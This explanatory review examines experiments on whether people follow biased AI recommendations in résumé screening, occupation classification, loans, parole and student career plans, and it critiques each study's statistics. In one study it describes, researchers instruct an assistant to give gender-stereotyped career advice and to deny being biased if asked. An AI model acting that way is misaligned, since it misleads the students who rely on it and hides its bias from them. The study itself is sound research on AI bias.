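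An experiment on ethnic bias in hiring advice also suggests that many people do not notice such bias. Rosenthal-von der Pütten and Sach (2024), in *Michael is better than Mehmet*, gave 260 people biased or unbiased advice, and about 60% did not notice the bias. Wilson and colleagues report that those who did notice it relied on the advice less.

### Taking an implicit association test first

About half of the participants in *No Thoughts Just AI* took an implicit association test before screening résumés, and the rest took it afterwards. This test measures how quickly people sort words or pictures when two categories share a key. If people sort faster when high-status words share a key with white faces than with Black faces, they are said to associate white people with status. Employers sometimes use these tests in training on unconscious bias.

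Participants who took the test first made less stereotyped choices than those who took it afterwards. Their preference for Black and Hispanic candidates was about 13 percentage points higher for high-status jobs, and their preference for Asian candidates was about 13 points lower for low-status jobs.

This evidence is promising but weak. The effect of the order differed significantly between high-status and low-status jobs, but none of the direct comparisons between the two orders was significant. The significant result also concerns choices in general, so it doesn't show that the test made people less likely to follow biased advice. Participants' test scores did not predict their decisions. If the test helped, it may have done so by reminding people of stereotypes, and a short notice might then work as well.

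### From race to gender

Every candidate in the résumé experiment had a man's name. Wilson and colleagues studied race because earlier work on AI résumé screening had found larger disparities by race than by gender. Participants followed the advice whichever group it favoured, with no significant difference between the Black, Asian and Hispanic comparisons. This suggests that, if people follow advice because it settles a close choice, they would also follow it when the candidates differ in gender.

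The effect found in the résumé experiment may not be the same size for biographies. People may start with different preferences. Without AI, participants in the résumé experiment had no clear racial preference, while those in the biography experiment favoured women as teachers. Race was also conspicuous on the résumés, where up to two associations pointed to it, whereas a biography may indicate gender only through a pronoun. Readers might therefore overlook a gender bias, or they might recognise it more easily because the stereotype of the woman teacher is familiar.

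The tasks also differ in whether they have a correct answer. Anna Keller is a professor whatever the AI recommends, and a recruiter who reads about her research has evidence against the label "teacher". People in the résumé experiment chose between equally qualified candidates, so no choice was correct and nobody had comparable evidence against the advice.

### Experiments with gender-biased advice

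*Stereotypical bias amplification and reversal in an experimental model of human interaction* (2025) provides more direct evidence. Participants selected traits for men and for women, first alone and then with a simulated AI that followed one of four patterns of bias. All four groups chose stereotyped traits at first, but their choices then changed according to the AI's pattern, and the effect was large. Gender-biased advice can therefore change people's judgements, though describing someone's character leaves more room for interpretation than identifying their job.

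*Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment with 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany. Each participant made 12 choices between two applicants, either to hire one for an arithmetic task or to lend one money. Some participants had no AI, some had a "fair" AI that ignored gender and nationality, and some had a "generic" AI that used both and strongly favoured men. Participants with an AI also saw how it had graded each characteristic, so the experiment does not show the effect of a recommendation alone.

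Without AI, the professionals slightly favoured women. With the fair AI, this preference disappeared, and with the generic AI they favoured men. They did not follow the advice closely. Even when the AI rated one applicant two grades above the other, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time. This weak influence was enough to reverse their preference for women because that preference was small.

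Participants also followed the generic AI as readily as the fair one, although they had been warned in the instructions that relying on it could lead them to discriminate. In interviews afterwards, they said they would put their company's interests before their own view of fairness, and asked for clearer guidance on when to override the AI.

Advice can also reduce a gender gap. Avery, Leibbrandt and Vecci (2023) ran field experiments on recruitment in the technology industry and found that showing evaluators an AI's scores closed a gap that otherwise disadvantaged women. They calculate that the AI would have to be substantially biased against women before it produced less gender diversity than evaluators without AI. An employer therefore needs to know how biased the AI is and how biased its recruiters are without it.

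The strongest evidence that people don't simply copy AI recommendations comes from working recruiters. Kaya and Bogers (2026), in *Human, Algorithm, or Both?*, analysed records of 58,765 vacancies at Jobindex, a Danish job portal. For each vacancy, an AI recommended 100 candidates. Recruiters could look through this list or skip it and search the database themselves. They contacted about 23 people per vacancy on average.

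The researchers divided the selection rate for women in the database by the rate for men, so a ratio of 1 means equal rates. For vacancies where recruiters used the list, the ratio was 0.71 among the AI's top candidates, 0.79 among the people recruiters contacted from the list, and 0.85 after recruiters added candidates from their own searches. When recruiters didn't use the list, the ratio was 0.81.

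The rise from 0.71 to 0.79 is informative because the people compared were on the same lists for the same vacancies. The difference between 0.85 and 0.81 is weaker evidence that the AI's list helped, because recruiters chose when to use it and may have skipped it for certain kinds of job.

Jobindex hides candidates' names, photographs and gender, so the recruiters probably did not set out to pick more women. They may have given weight to different parts of a CV than the AI did, or responded to wording that hints at gender. The ratio is a form of demographic parity, which does not account for whether a candidate suits the job. A low value can therefore reflect the kinds of vacancies on offer, and a higher value does not show that recruiters corrected wrong recommendations.

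Unlike the crowd workers, these recruiters knew the work, viewed more than 100 CVs per vacancy on average and could look beyond the AI's list. The crowd workers had to choose four of eight biographies in a task they could barely do alone. People may copy the AI less when they have the skill and time to form their own view, but no experiment here varied skill or time. All these participants were judging strangers, unlike students who ask a chatbot which career would suit them.

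## Experiments in which people also saw an explanation

The crowd workers in Peng and colleagues' experiment could hardly tell right recommendations from wrong ones when looking for teachers. Showing people why the AI made each recommendation might help them reject those made for bad reasons. For a text classifier, the explanation is usually feature-based, which means it highlights the words that most influenced the prediction. A recruiter who saw that Anna Keller's "teacher" label depended on the word "she" might override the label.

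Schoeffer and colleagues tested this idea on 600 people from Prolific, a website for paid online studies. Each participant read 14 biographies, each with an AI recommendation, and decided whether the person described was a professor or a teacher. The researchers randomly divided the participants into three equal groups. One saw no explanation, the second saw highlighted words relevant to the job, and the third saw highlighted words associated with gender. The biographies and recommendations were the same for everyone, so any difference between the groups beyond chance must come from the highlighting.

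The researchers wanted to know how explanations affect distributive fairness, the fairness of outcomes, which they measured by the two error-rate disparities.

### Two classifiers with separate vocabularies

The highlights came from two working logistic regression classifiers whose vocabularies had no words in common. The researchers built both vocabularies from the 5,000 most frequent words in the biographies, after excluding a list of common words.

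A word counted as task-relevant if it was more frequent in biographies of professors, or of teachers, than in those of any of the other 26 occupations. This had to hold for women's and men's biographies separately. The resulting vocabulary had 543 words, including "faculty", "kindergarten" and "phd".

To build the gendered vocabulary, the researchers drew 6,440 biographies each of women professors, men professors, women teachers and men teachers. They trained a classifier to predict gender from these biographies and kept the 5% of words with the largest weights in either direction. These 214 words include pronouns, "husband" and "wife", but also "dance", "art" and "engineering".

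After training on the balanced sample of professors and teachers, the task-relevant classifier achieved an F1 score of 0.87 and the gendered one 0.77. (F1 combines precision and the true positive rate, and is often close to accuracy when the two classes are the same size.)

The gendered classifier's score is surprisingly high. Pronouns alone would correctly label only about 57.5% of people in such a sample. Many of the other words must therefore help predict the job. "Engineering", for example, probably suggests a professor because few schools teach it. So some of the gendered highlights were relevant to the task and may have looked reasonable to participants.

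### How LIME highlights words

The researchers chose the highlights using LIME, a widely used method that works with any classifier. LIME makes many copies of a biography, deletes different words at random from each, and runs the classifier on every copy. It then fits a simple model that predicts the classifier's output from which words are present, counting copies closer to the original more heavily. The words with the largest weights in the simple model matter most to the prediction.

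For example, the toy classifier gives Keller's sentence without the pronoun a 52% probability of "professor". Deleting "published" lowers this to 31%, deleting "students" raises it to 67%, and deleting "classroom" raises it to 57%. In the experiment's colours, "published" would be strongly blue, for professor, while "students" would be orange, for teacher, and "classroom" a paler orange.

The researchers chose logistic regression so that the explanations would match how the classifiers worked. But even an accurate explanation shows only what influenced the classifier. If a schoolteacher's biography mentions research and the classifier labels the teacher a professor, LIME will correctly highlight "research", which makes the wrong label look more plausible.

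### Fourteen hard biographies

The researchers started with 16,221 biographies that they had not used to train the classifiers. They kept those of 50 to 100 words for which both classifiers predicted the same occupation, with similar probabilities of no more than 80%. This left 690. They read these and removed any that were too easy, full of jargon or misspelled, or that had too many or too few highlighted words. They chose 14 of the remaining 38 by majority vote.

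| Person | AI recommendation | Right? | Biographies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Woman teacher | Teacher | Yes | 3 |
| Woman professor | Teacher | No | 3 |
| Woman professor | Professor | Yes | 1 |
| Man teacher | Teacher | Yes | 1 |
| Man teacher | Professor | No | 3 |
| Man professor | Professor | Yes | 3 |

The AI was right about 8 of the 14 people, or 57%. All six errors were stereotype-consistent. It mislabelled three of the four women professors but none of the three men, and three of the four men teachers but none of the three women. In each occupation, the error rates for men and women therefore differed by 75 percentage points.

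The researchers included the two correct recommendations that went against the stereotype so that participants would not conclude that the AI called every woman a teacher and every man a professor. Both always appeared among the first five, because people who see too many errors early tend to rely on an AI less. Participants earned five pence for each correct answer on top of their hourly pay.

### Four possible outcomes

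Besides corrective and detrimental overrides, Schoeffer and colleagues name the two ways of following a recommendation.

| | Participant follows it | Participant overrides it |
|---|---|---|
| Recommendation is right | Correct adherence | Detrimental override |
| Recommendation is wrong | Detrimental adherence | Corrective override |

Participants' accuracy is the share of correct adherence plus the share of corrective overrides.

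An explanation improves appropriate reliance if it raises the number of corrective overrides relative to detrimental ones. If it raises both in proportion, people have become more sceptical of the AI but no better at spotting its mistakes. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) formalises this distinction. It defines reliance as the probability that someone follows the AI, and separately measures what people lose by failing to tell cases apart.

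### What the highlighting changed

| | No explanation | Task-relevant words | Gendered words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 59.5% | 56.9% | 58.0% |
| Right answers out of 14 | 8.3 | 8.0 | 8.1 |
| Disparity, professors labelled teachers | 19.3 points | Wider | 9.7 points |
| Disparity, teachers labelled professors | 19.0 points | Wider | Narrower |
| Fairness rating of the AI (1 to 5) | Not asked | 3.53 | 2.54 |

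Neither kind of highlighting made participants more accurate, and accuracy did not differ significantly between the three groups. The study was large enough to be informative, with about 200 people in each group and a margin of error of a little under 3 points for a difference in accuracy. Highlighting may have lowered accuracy by several points, but it is unlikely to have raised it by more than one.

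Participants in all three groups got about 8 answers right, which is what they would have got by copying every recommendation, although they overrode many of them. They had some skill at choosing which recommendations to override, since someone who overrode 40% at random would get only about 51% right, but explanations did not improve that skill.

The explanations did change how often people overrode the AI. *When Should Humans Override AI?*, a University of Texas summary by Gallaga, reports that participants were 4.5 percentage points more likely to override a recommendation with gendered highlighting than with task-relevant highlighting. The next table compares each kind of highlighting with no explanation. The *p*-value is the probability of a difference at least as large as the one observed if the highlighting had no effect.

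| Type of override | Men's biographies | Women's biographies |
|---|---|---|
| Corrective, task-relevant words | Fewer (*p* = 0.011) | No change (*p* = 0.834) |
| Detrimental, task-relevant words | Fewer | More (*p* = 0.013) |
| Corrective, gendered words | No change (*p* = 0.588) | More (*p* = 0.083) |
| Detrimental, gendered words | More (*p* = 0.078) | More (*p* = 0.110) |

The AI labelled most of the men as professors and most of the women as teachers. Participants who saw gendered highlighting therefore overrode stereotypical labels more often, mostly by changing women's labels from teacher to professor, whether or not the women were professors.

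Schoeffer and colleagues conclude that task-relevant highlighting reinforced the stereotype. The results for men fit this conclusion, because participants left more of them labelled as professors, including men who were teachers. But participants also changed more women teachers' labels to "professor", which goes against the stereotype. It might be more accurate to say that task-relevant highlighting made participants choose "professor" more often for both men and women. The disparities widened because the increase was larger for men.

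### How a disparity can shrink without better judgement

The fall from 19.3 to 9.7 points with gendered highlighting came from errors moving from one group to another, and accuracy did not rise.

The next table starts from the error rates of participants who saw no explanation, rounded and applied to 100 people of each kind. The last column shows what would happen if participants wrongly labelled five fewer women professors and five fewer men teachers, but five more men professors and five more women teachers.

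| Errors per 100 people | No explanation | After the shift |
|---|---|---|
| Women professors labelled teachers | 41 | 36 |
| Men professors labelled teachers | 22 | 27 |
| Men teachers labelled professors | 59 | 54 |
| Women teachers labelled professors | 40 | 45 |
| All errors | 162 | 162 |
| Disparity, professors labelled teachers | 19 | 9 |
| Disparity, teachers labelled professors | 19 | 9 |

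Both disparities fall by more than half, although the number of errors is the same. In an even more extreme case, a participant who ignores the biographies and tosses a coin would, on average, get 7 of the 14 right, only one fewer than the AI, and have no disparity.

The shift still has some value. If someone has to be mislabelled, there is a good case for spreading the harm evenly between women and men. Five more women professors would also appear in searches for professors, though five men professors would no longer appear. An employer who saw only the smaller disparity might conclude that its recruiters had learned to catch the AI's mistakes, when they had only become more likely to override certain labels.

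The improvement also depends on the direction of the AI's errors. Suppose participants mislabelled 30 of every 100 people in all four groups. After the same shift, they would mislabel 25 women professors and 35 men professors, creating a 10-point disparity. Schoeffer and colleagues therefore recommend measuring the disparity and also checking whether people override more of the AI's wrong recommendations.

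### A preference for "professor"

Participants were more willing to override the label "teacher" than the label "professor". The AI made three errors of each kind, but participants without explanations mislabelled about 49% of teachers and 32% of professors. These figures are averages of the rates for women and men.

This matters because six of the seven people the AI called teachers were women. Anyone who distrusted that label would override more recommendations about women, and could seem to be correcting a gender bias. To separate the two explanations, the researchers looked at recommendations that went against the stereotype. Participants overrode the correct label "teacher" for a man much more often than the correct label "professor" for a woman. This suggests that the label mattered more than the person's gender, though the comparison uses only one biography of each kind.

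A participant who ignored gender could therefore have reduced the disparities by accident. Someone who accepted every "professor" recommendation and overrode half of the "teacher" ones at random would reduce both disparities from the AI's 75 points to 37.5. This person would get 7.5 of the 14 answers right on average, compared with 8 for someone who copied the AI.

### Fairness ratings and overrides

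After the task, participants who had seen highlights rated three statements from 1 to 5: that the AI's procedures were free of bias, that they upheld ethical standards, and that it was fair to consider the highlighted words. The average rating was 3.53 with task-relevant highlighting and 2.54 with gendered highlighting.

Both groups had seen the same recommendations, with the same disparities of 75 points. Participants judged the AI by the words it used and could not see its error rates. In effect, they applied the standard of fairness through unawareness and considered the AI fair when it did not highlight gender. Schoeffer and colleagues warn that someone could exploit this by designing explanations that hide the use of gender, a practice known as fairwashing.

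People who thought the AI was less fair overrode it more. Those who rated its fairness lowest overrode 52% of its recommendations, and those who rated it highest overrode 31%. But as ratings fell, corrective and detrimental overrides rose at about the same rate, so people who thought the AI was less fair were no better at finding its errors.

The ratings could account for most of the difference in overrides between the two groups. Overrides fell by 21 points across the four steps of the scale, or about 5 points per step. The groups' ratings differed by almost exactly one step, and their override rates by 4.5 points.

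This does not prove that perceived unfairness causes overrides, because participants rated the AI's fairness after making their decisions. Someone who had often overridden the AI might have rated it as unfair to be consistent. The researchers put the questions last because asking about fairness first could have changed the decisions.

### How far the results carry over

The experiment had no group without AI recommendations, so the 19-point disparities in the group without explanations could come from the AI, from participants' own stereotypes or from the particular biographies. The three groups can still be compared with one another, but the experiment doesn't show whether people were fairer with this AI than on their own.

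The AI was also wrong much more often than an ordinary classifier. The task-relevant model misclassified 6 of the 14 people in the experiment, but on the full test data it would misclassify roughly one person in eight. Real classifiers also make some errors that go against the stereotype. The experiment included none, so it cannot show how explanations would affect people's response to such errors.

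These choices made the experiment more sensitive, because participants who see few errors have few chances to correct any. They also mean that the disparities of 19 or 9.7 points are not estimates for a real recruiting tool. If an AI were right about seven people in eight, overriding more of its recommendations regardless of whether they were right would also reduce accuracy much more.

Using only 14 biographies is also a problem. The 600 participants made 8,400 decisions, but all the evidence about male professors comes from three texts. An unusual highlight in one of them could have affected a third of the decisions about that group. Repeating the experiment with several hundred biographies, each seen by fewer people, would better test whether the pattern is general.

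Several results are statistically weak. The text of the paper gives *p*-values for 11 comparisons of override rates between groups. A strict correction for that many comparisons would require a *p*-value below about 0.0045. The smallest is 0.005, for the difference in total overrides between the two kinds of highlighting, so it only just passes, if at all. The correction is probably too strict because the comparisons overlap, but the marginal results for gendered highlighting need to be replicated.

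In February 2023, Schoeffer, De-Arteaga and Kuehl circulated a version of *On Explanations, Fairness, and Appropriate Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making* that described the fall in corrective overrides with task-relevant highlighting as significant. The published version calls it marginal (*p* = 0.097). Both versions report that accuracy did not improve.

Real explanations would usually highlight words of both kinds. A participant might then discount "she" and consider "research", which nobody in this experiment could do. The participants were also members of the public, paid a few pence per answer, and recruiters may know better what a professor's biography looks like. At the Danish job portal, Kaya and Bogers found that lists of candidates were fairer where recruiters had deliberated more, but they did not test explanations.

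### Telling people that the AI is biased

Schoeffer and colleagues suggest that telling people directly how the AI treats different groups might be more useful. Goyal, Baumler and colleagues tested this kind of disclosure in an experiment on loans (*The Impact of Explanations on Fairness in Human-AI Decision-Making*, 2024).

The researchers analysed the answers of 350 people in the United States, each of whom judged whether 20 loan applicants would repay on time. The applicants came from records of a lending website, to which the researchers added an invented gender or university. They set up the data so that women repaid on time less often than men, and trained a logistic regression model on it. In every set of ten applicants, the model predicted that two of the five women and three of the five men would repay.

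Some participants could see the applicant's gender, so the bias was direct. Others saw only the university, which served as a proxy for gender because some were women's colleges. Some participants in each group also saw a chart of how much each feature counted for or against the applicant.

After participants had judged ten applicants, the researchers told all of them that the AI's acceptance rate for women was about 65% of its rate for men. They added that decision-makers should keep this figure above 80%, a rule of thumb from US discrimination law. Some of the participants who saw applicants' universities also learned which colleges mostly admitted women, while the rest of that group got only a general warning about proxies. Then all participants judged ten more applicants.

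Goyal and colleagues measured parity, the acceptance rate for women divided by the rate for men, so 1 means equal rates. The AI's parity was 0.67. The table shows how much participants' parity changed. An asterisk marks changes that remained significant after a correction for multiple tests. The first row combines the two university groups because they had not yet received different information.

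| What changed | Gender visible | University visible, general warning | University visible, women's colleges named |
|---|---|---|---|
| Added explanations | −0.13* | −0.10* | −0.10* |
| Added disclosure, without explanations | +0.09 | +0.04 | +0.06 |
| Added disclosure, with explanations | +0.09 | +0.10* | +0.16* |
| Added both, compared with neither | +0.01 | −0.03 | +0.03 |

Explanations alone made decisions less equal. When gender was visible, participants with explanations accepted 13 percentage points fewer women, even though they rated the AI as much less fair. When only the university was visible, they accepted 7 percentage points fewer women and did not notice the unfairness. Goyal and colleagues suggest that explanations helped people rationalise the AI's predictions instead of questioning them.

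Disclosure significantly improved parity only for people who had explanations and saw universities. The largest gain came when the researchers also named the women's colleges, after which participants' acceptance of women rose by 10 points. But the last row shows that people with both explanations and disclosure were no fairer than people with neither, so disclosure roughly offset the harm done by the explanations.

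The design makes the effect of disclosure harder to judge. Every participant received some form of disclosure between the two rounds, so we can't tell how much their decisions would have changed through practice alone. The message also told people what target to aim for, so some of the gain may come from that instruction rather than from knowing about the bias.

Among participants who saw both explanations and universities, accuracy fell by about 2 points when they received the disclosure. This is partly because the researchers built the data so that women repaid less often, so accepting more women lowers expected accuracy. But when a woman professor is labelled a teacher, correcting the label makes the decision both fairer and more accurate.

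Some participants trusted the AI even after learning about its bias. One wrote that "if the AI is discriminating it probably has a good reason to". Others wanted to correct the bias but couldn't remember which colleges were for women. A recruiter would have similar trouble with proxies for gender in biographies, because these far outnumber the colleges in the experiment.

In both experiments, explanations that seemed neutral because they showed task-relevant words or university names made the AI look acceptable, and decisions became less equal between women and men. When the explanations showed gender, the results differed. Gendered highlighting led people to resist the AI in one experiment, while a chart that included gender led people to accept fewer women in the other.

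One possible reason is that the loan charts showed gender alongside other features, such as the size of the loan, which gave participants acceptable reasons other than gender to agree with the AI. The biographies with gendered highlighting offered few such reasons. Participants in the loan task were also predicting an outcome and may have thought gender helped predict it, while each biography described someone who already had a job. Neither experiment tested these possible reasons directly. The measures also differ, since parity, unlike the error-rate disparities, is calculated without the true outcome.

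### A more favourable result on parole decisions

Daish, Dix and colleagues (2026), in *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making*, report that explaining the AI's bias to people made them fairer. They asked 48 people in the United States to decide whether to grant parole. The candidates' criminal histories came from real records, and the researchers assigned the same histories to Black men, Black women, white men and white women.

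Each participant made decisions without AI, with AI recommendations, and with recommendations plus a chart. The chart showed the strength and direction of the AI's racial bias and which features contributed to it. The recommendations and the bias in the charts were simulated. The recommendations were right half the time, so following them could not improve accuracy.

Accuracy was about 60% in all three conditions, and participants agreed with the AI about as often with the chart as without it. But the average gap between their accuracy for men and for women fell from 24.5 points without AI to 11.0 points with the chart, and the gap by race fell from 26.6 to 11.1 points. Most of the other measures of fairness also improved significantly compared with those without AI.

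A simpler explanation for these results is that people made different numbers of decisions in each condition: 8 without AI, 16 with recommendations alone and 32 with the chart. The researchers calculated the absolute gap for each participant and averaged the gaps. With 8 decisions, the gap compares four men with four women, so one lucky guess changes it by 25 percentage points. Because the gaps are absolute, these chance differences do not cancel out in the average.

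The last column below shows the average gap expected from participants with no bias, who have a 60% chance of being right about each candidate.

| Condition | Decisions | Gap by sex | Gap by race | Expected from chance alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 8 | 24.5 | 26.6 | 27 |
| AI recommendations | 16 | 17.2 | 16.7 | 19 |
| AI recommendations and chart | 32 | 11.0 | 11.1 | 14 |

Chance alone would produce gaps at least as large as those observed, and the chance gaps would shrink in the same way. Daish and colleagues recognised this risk and ran a simulation before the experiment. They say the number of decisions had no significant effect in the simulation, which is hard to reconcile with this calculation.

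They also report that the share of participants' parole denials that were correct rose from 45% without AI to 63% with the chart. But half of the candidates went on to reoffend, and someone who judges 60% of such candidates correctly must be right in more than half of their denials. The 45% must therefore come from averaging over people who each denied parole only a few times.

The chart may still help, but this experiment cannot show that it does. The researchers could check by drawing eight decisions at random from each condition, balanced by sex and race, and recalculating the gaps. If the chart made people fairer, their gaps should still be smaller with equal numbers of decisions.

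## Experiments with language models that suggest careers

When a classifier labels a person's current occupation, researchers can check the label against the job she actually has. They can't count errors this way when a student asks a chatbot which career would suit her, because she has no job yet, and a suggestion such as teaching may be good advice. They can instead check whether the advice changes when only the person's gender changes, and whether it changes in the direction of a stereotype.

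A classifier picks one label from a fixed list, while a language model writes whole paragraphs about the person's strengths and prospects. It could recommend management to both a man and a woman but call him ambitious and her supportive, so a full test has to measure the wording as well as the recommended job.

*Contaminated Collaboration* (Hossain, Rabbi and colleagues, 2026) measured both and tested whether a model's stereotypes end up in what students write with its help.

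### Career plans for four fictional graduates

The researchers asked 123 students in Bangladesh, most of them close to graduating, to write a career plan of at least 200 words for a fictional recent graduate. The researchers had written four graduate biographies, each in a male and a female version that differed only in name and pronouns. Each biography describes two experiences that show initiative and two that show care for others. For example, one graduate built a working circuit prototype, started a photography business, helped communities after floods and counselled new students.

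Each student wrote about one graduate. The researchers randomly assigned 40 students to work without AI, 41 to use a "neutral" assistant and 42 to use a biased one. Both assistants were Llama-3.3-70B with different hidden instructions. The researchers told the neutral assistant to consider only the person's experiences, skills and interests. They told the biased one that men are naturally ambitious and suited to leadership, that women are naturally warm and supportive, and that it should suggest jobs to match. They also told it to deny being biased if anyone asked.

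Students with an assistant had to send it at least three messages and wrote the final text themselves. They worked in a laboratory so they could not consult other AI tools.

### The agency score and the stereotype congruence rate

Psychologists call behaviour agentic if it is independent, goal-directed or aimed at achievement, and communal if it is warm or cooperative. Stereotypes associate agentic behaviour with men and communal behaviour with women. Hossain and colleagues used an existing classifier to label every sentence of a plan as agentic or communal. A plan's agency score is the share of its sentences labelled agentic, so a plan with nine of its twelve sentences labelled agentic scores 0.75. The classifier was about 92% accurate on its own test data.

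The stereotype congruence rate measures the choice of job. An occupation counts as male-typed if men hold more than 60% of the jobs in it, according to US figures from the Bureau of Labor Statistics, and as female-typed if women do. All others are neutral. The rate is

congruent plans / all plans

where a plan is congruent if it suggests a male-typed job for a man or a female-typed job for a woman. Neutral jobs count in the total but never as congruent.

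| | No AI | Neutral model | Biased model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stereotype congruence rate | 0.450 | 0.390 | 0.714 |
| Agency score, plans for men | 0.750 | 0.676 | 0.723 |
| Agency score, plans for women | 0.632 | 0.644 | 0.481 |
| Difference in agency | 0.117 | 0.032 | 0.242 |

Students who used the biased model suggested a congruent job in 30 of 42 plans. This rate is significantly higher than with the neutral model (*p* = 0.004) or without AI (*p* = 0.024), though the second difference would not be significant after a strict correction for three comparisons. The rates without AI and with the neutral model do not differ significantly.

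The biased model also changed how students described women. In the biased-model group, just under half of the sentences in plans about women were agentic, compared with almost two thirds in the other two groups. The scores for men did not differ significantly between the groups, and there is no sign that the biased model made students describe men as more ambitious. However, each group had only about 20 plans about men, so the study could have missed a moderate change.

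The results were much the same when the model wrote alone. Before the experiment, the researchers had it write 1,600 plans to check that the instructions worked. The biased instructions lowered its agency score for women from 0.591 to 0.288 and left its score for men almost unchanged, at 0.610 and 0.631. Students therefore toned down the model's language about women but did not remove the difference.

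### What a gender-blind adviser would score

An adviser who never learns a person's gender will still make many congruent suggestions by chance, so a congruence rate of 0.450 does not show that students stereotyped nearly half of the graduates.

Suppose this adviser suggests a male-typed job with probability *m* and a female-typed job with probability *f*, whoever the person is. If *w* is the share of biographies that describe women, the expected rate is

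w × f + (1 − w) × m

When half of the biographies describe women, the adviser's expected rate of congruent suggestions is (f + m) / 2. The probabilities f and m cannot add up to more than 1, so this rate cannot exceed 0.5. An adviser who recommends engineering to everyone reaches 0.5, because the suggestion is congruent for every man and for no woman.

The groups in the experiment were not perfectly balanced by gender. The biased group had 23 biographies of women and 19 of men, which raises its ceiling to 23/42, or 0.548. The ceiling is 0.500 for the group without AI and 0.512 for the group with the neutral model. Only the biased group's rate, 0.714, is above its ceiling.

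Although the group is small, it is unlikely to have exceeded its ceiling by luck. With the biased model, students suggested female-typed jobs for 16 of the 23 women. They suggested male-typed jobs for 14 of the 19 men, so at most five men received female-typed ones. If gender made no difference, a gap this large would occur about once in 80 experiments.

An adviser's congruence rate can be below the ceiling even when its suggestions depend on gender. For example, an adviser that suggests male-typed jobs to 80% of men and neutral jobs to everyone else has a congruence rate of only 0.4 in a balanced group, although it never suggests a male-typed job to a woman. To find such cases, researchers need to compare the kinds of jobs suggested to men with those suggested to women.

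The next table makes this comparison for the plans the model wrote alone.

| Instructions | Person | Male-typed | Female-typed | Neutral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | Man | 67.5% | 0.8% | 31.8% |
| Neutral | Woman | 67.5% | 2.8% | 29.8% |
| Biased | Man | 54.5% | 0.0% | 45.5% |
| Biased | Woman | 0.0% | 93.5% | 6.5% |

With neutral instructions, the model treated men and women almost identically, but it hardly ever suggested a female-typed job to anyone. The students who used it followed a similar pattern, with male-typed jobs for 62% of the men and 60% of the women. These results are balanced by gender but still skewed towards male-typed jobs, given that the biographies gave as much space to counselling and volunteering as to circuits and business. Such an adviser disadvantages anyone, man or woman, who would make a good social worker.

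Hossain and colleagues suggest that a well-configured assistant may reduce the stereotyping that people show without AI, since the neutral group had the lowest congruence rate. The rate is poor evidence for this because a gender-blind adviser can score anything from 0 to 0.5 depending on its mix of jobs. The neutral group's 0.390 is therefore not necessarily fairer than the 0.450 of the group without AI. The order of these two groups also reverses if an occupation needs only a 55% majority to count as gender-typed (0.512 with the neutral model and 0.500 without AI), while the biased group's rate remains much higher at 0.786.

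The agency scores support the suggestion somewhat better, because the difference between men and women was significant without AI (*p* = 0.045) but not with the neutral model. However, the margin of error for the neutral group runs from −0.054 to +0.122, which includes the difference of 0.117 found without AI. The researchers attribute the lack of significance to the small sample rather than to an absence of bias.

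### Which jobs count as stereotyped

The congruence rate depends on who does a job in the United States, which doesn't always match people's beliefs about the job. The researchers counted "teacher" as an elementary or middle school teacher, so suggesting it to a woman is congruent. They would have had to count "professor" as neutral, because women hold roughly half of US postsecondary teaching jobs. An adviser that suggested "teacher" to every woman and "professor" to every man would score only 0.5 in a balanced group, even though every suggestion followed the stereotype.

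Some of the other labels are debatable. Students suggested 56 job titles, and the researchers matched most of them to official categories by hand. They put "politician" under social and community service managers, a category that is 73.9% women, so a plan in which a woman enters politics counts as stereotyped. They classed most kinds of entrepreneur as chief executives, which is male-typed, but put "social entrepreneur" in the same female-typed category as "politician" and classed the owner of a photography business as a photographer, which is neutral. The matching is worth repeating with people who do not know which group a plan came from.

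US figures may also be a poor guide to what students in Bangladesh regard as a man's or a woman's job, which makes it less certain that the students recognised the suggested jobs as stereotyped. Hossain and colleagues used US figures because Bangladesh has no detailed public ones and because the model was trained mostly on Western text. This choice cannot explain the difference between the groups, since the same labels applied to all three.

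### Bias by instruction

The experiment shows that a biased assistant can influence students' writing. It doesn't show how often assistants are biased, because the researchers instructed this one to be biased. Whether models stereotype without such instructions is a separate question, but *AI Advice Reinforces Traditional Gender Roles* (Born, Curhan and Bowles, 2026) found that four leading models recommended lower salary targets to women than to men.

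The neutral assistant also had special instructions, which explicitly told it to avoid bias and stereotypical job suggestions. A student who opens a chatbot at home gets neither set of instructions, so the experiment has no group that matches everyday use.

The students were 72% men, which could matter if men accept stereotypes about women more readily. Among plans written by men, the biased group's difference in agency was slightly larger, at 0.264. (The groups in that analysis add up to 91 people, although the study had only 89 men.) With 34 women across three groups, the researchers could not test whether women responded differently.

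The experiment is also limited because it used one model and only four biographies. The drop in agentic language about women appeared in three of the four, so the result does not depend on a single unusual text.

It is also unclear how much of the text the students wrote themselves. The survey afterwards included the option that they had asked the AI to write the plan and then edited it. If many did so, the experiment mostly shows that students leave a model's stereotypes in place when they edit. An employer or careers office would read the same text either way, but only a test of the students' own views could show whether the assistant had changed their minds.

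### Did the students notice?

When asked in a survey after the task, none of the students who had used an assistant reported noticing anything unusual about its suggestions. Students with the biased model rated its influence on their choice of career slightly lower than those with the neutral model did (3.50 compared with 3.71 on a scale from 1 to 5).

The researchers conclude that students can absorb stereotypes without knowing it. That may be true, but some students may have skipped the question about unusual suggestions, which was optional and had to be answered in writing. Each student also saw only one biography, so a student who got "human resources manager" for a woman with experience of helping others could not know that the model would have suggested something else for a man.

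The students knew that the AI had influenced them. Both groups rated its influence on their writing at about 4 ("quite a bit"). But they apparently missed the pattern in its advice, which appears across many people and is hard to see from a single case. Recruiters who use an assistant for dozens of candidates would have a better chance of noticing such a pattern.

People were similarly unaware of bias in experiments on political and social opinions. In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues, 2023), 1,506 people wrote about whether social media is good for society. Some used an assistant that favoured one side, and it shifted both what they wrote and the opinions they gave in a survey afterwards. Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and colleagues found the same kind of shift in two experiments with 2,582 people, most of whom were unaware of the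 bias (*Biased AI writing assistants shift users' attitudes on societal issues*, 2025). Both studies measured attitudes after the task, but Hossain and colleagues did not.

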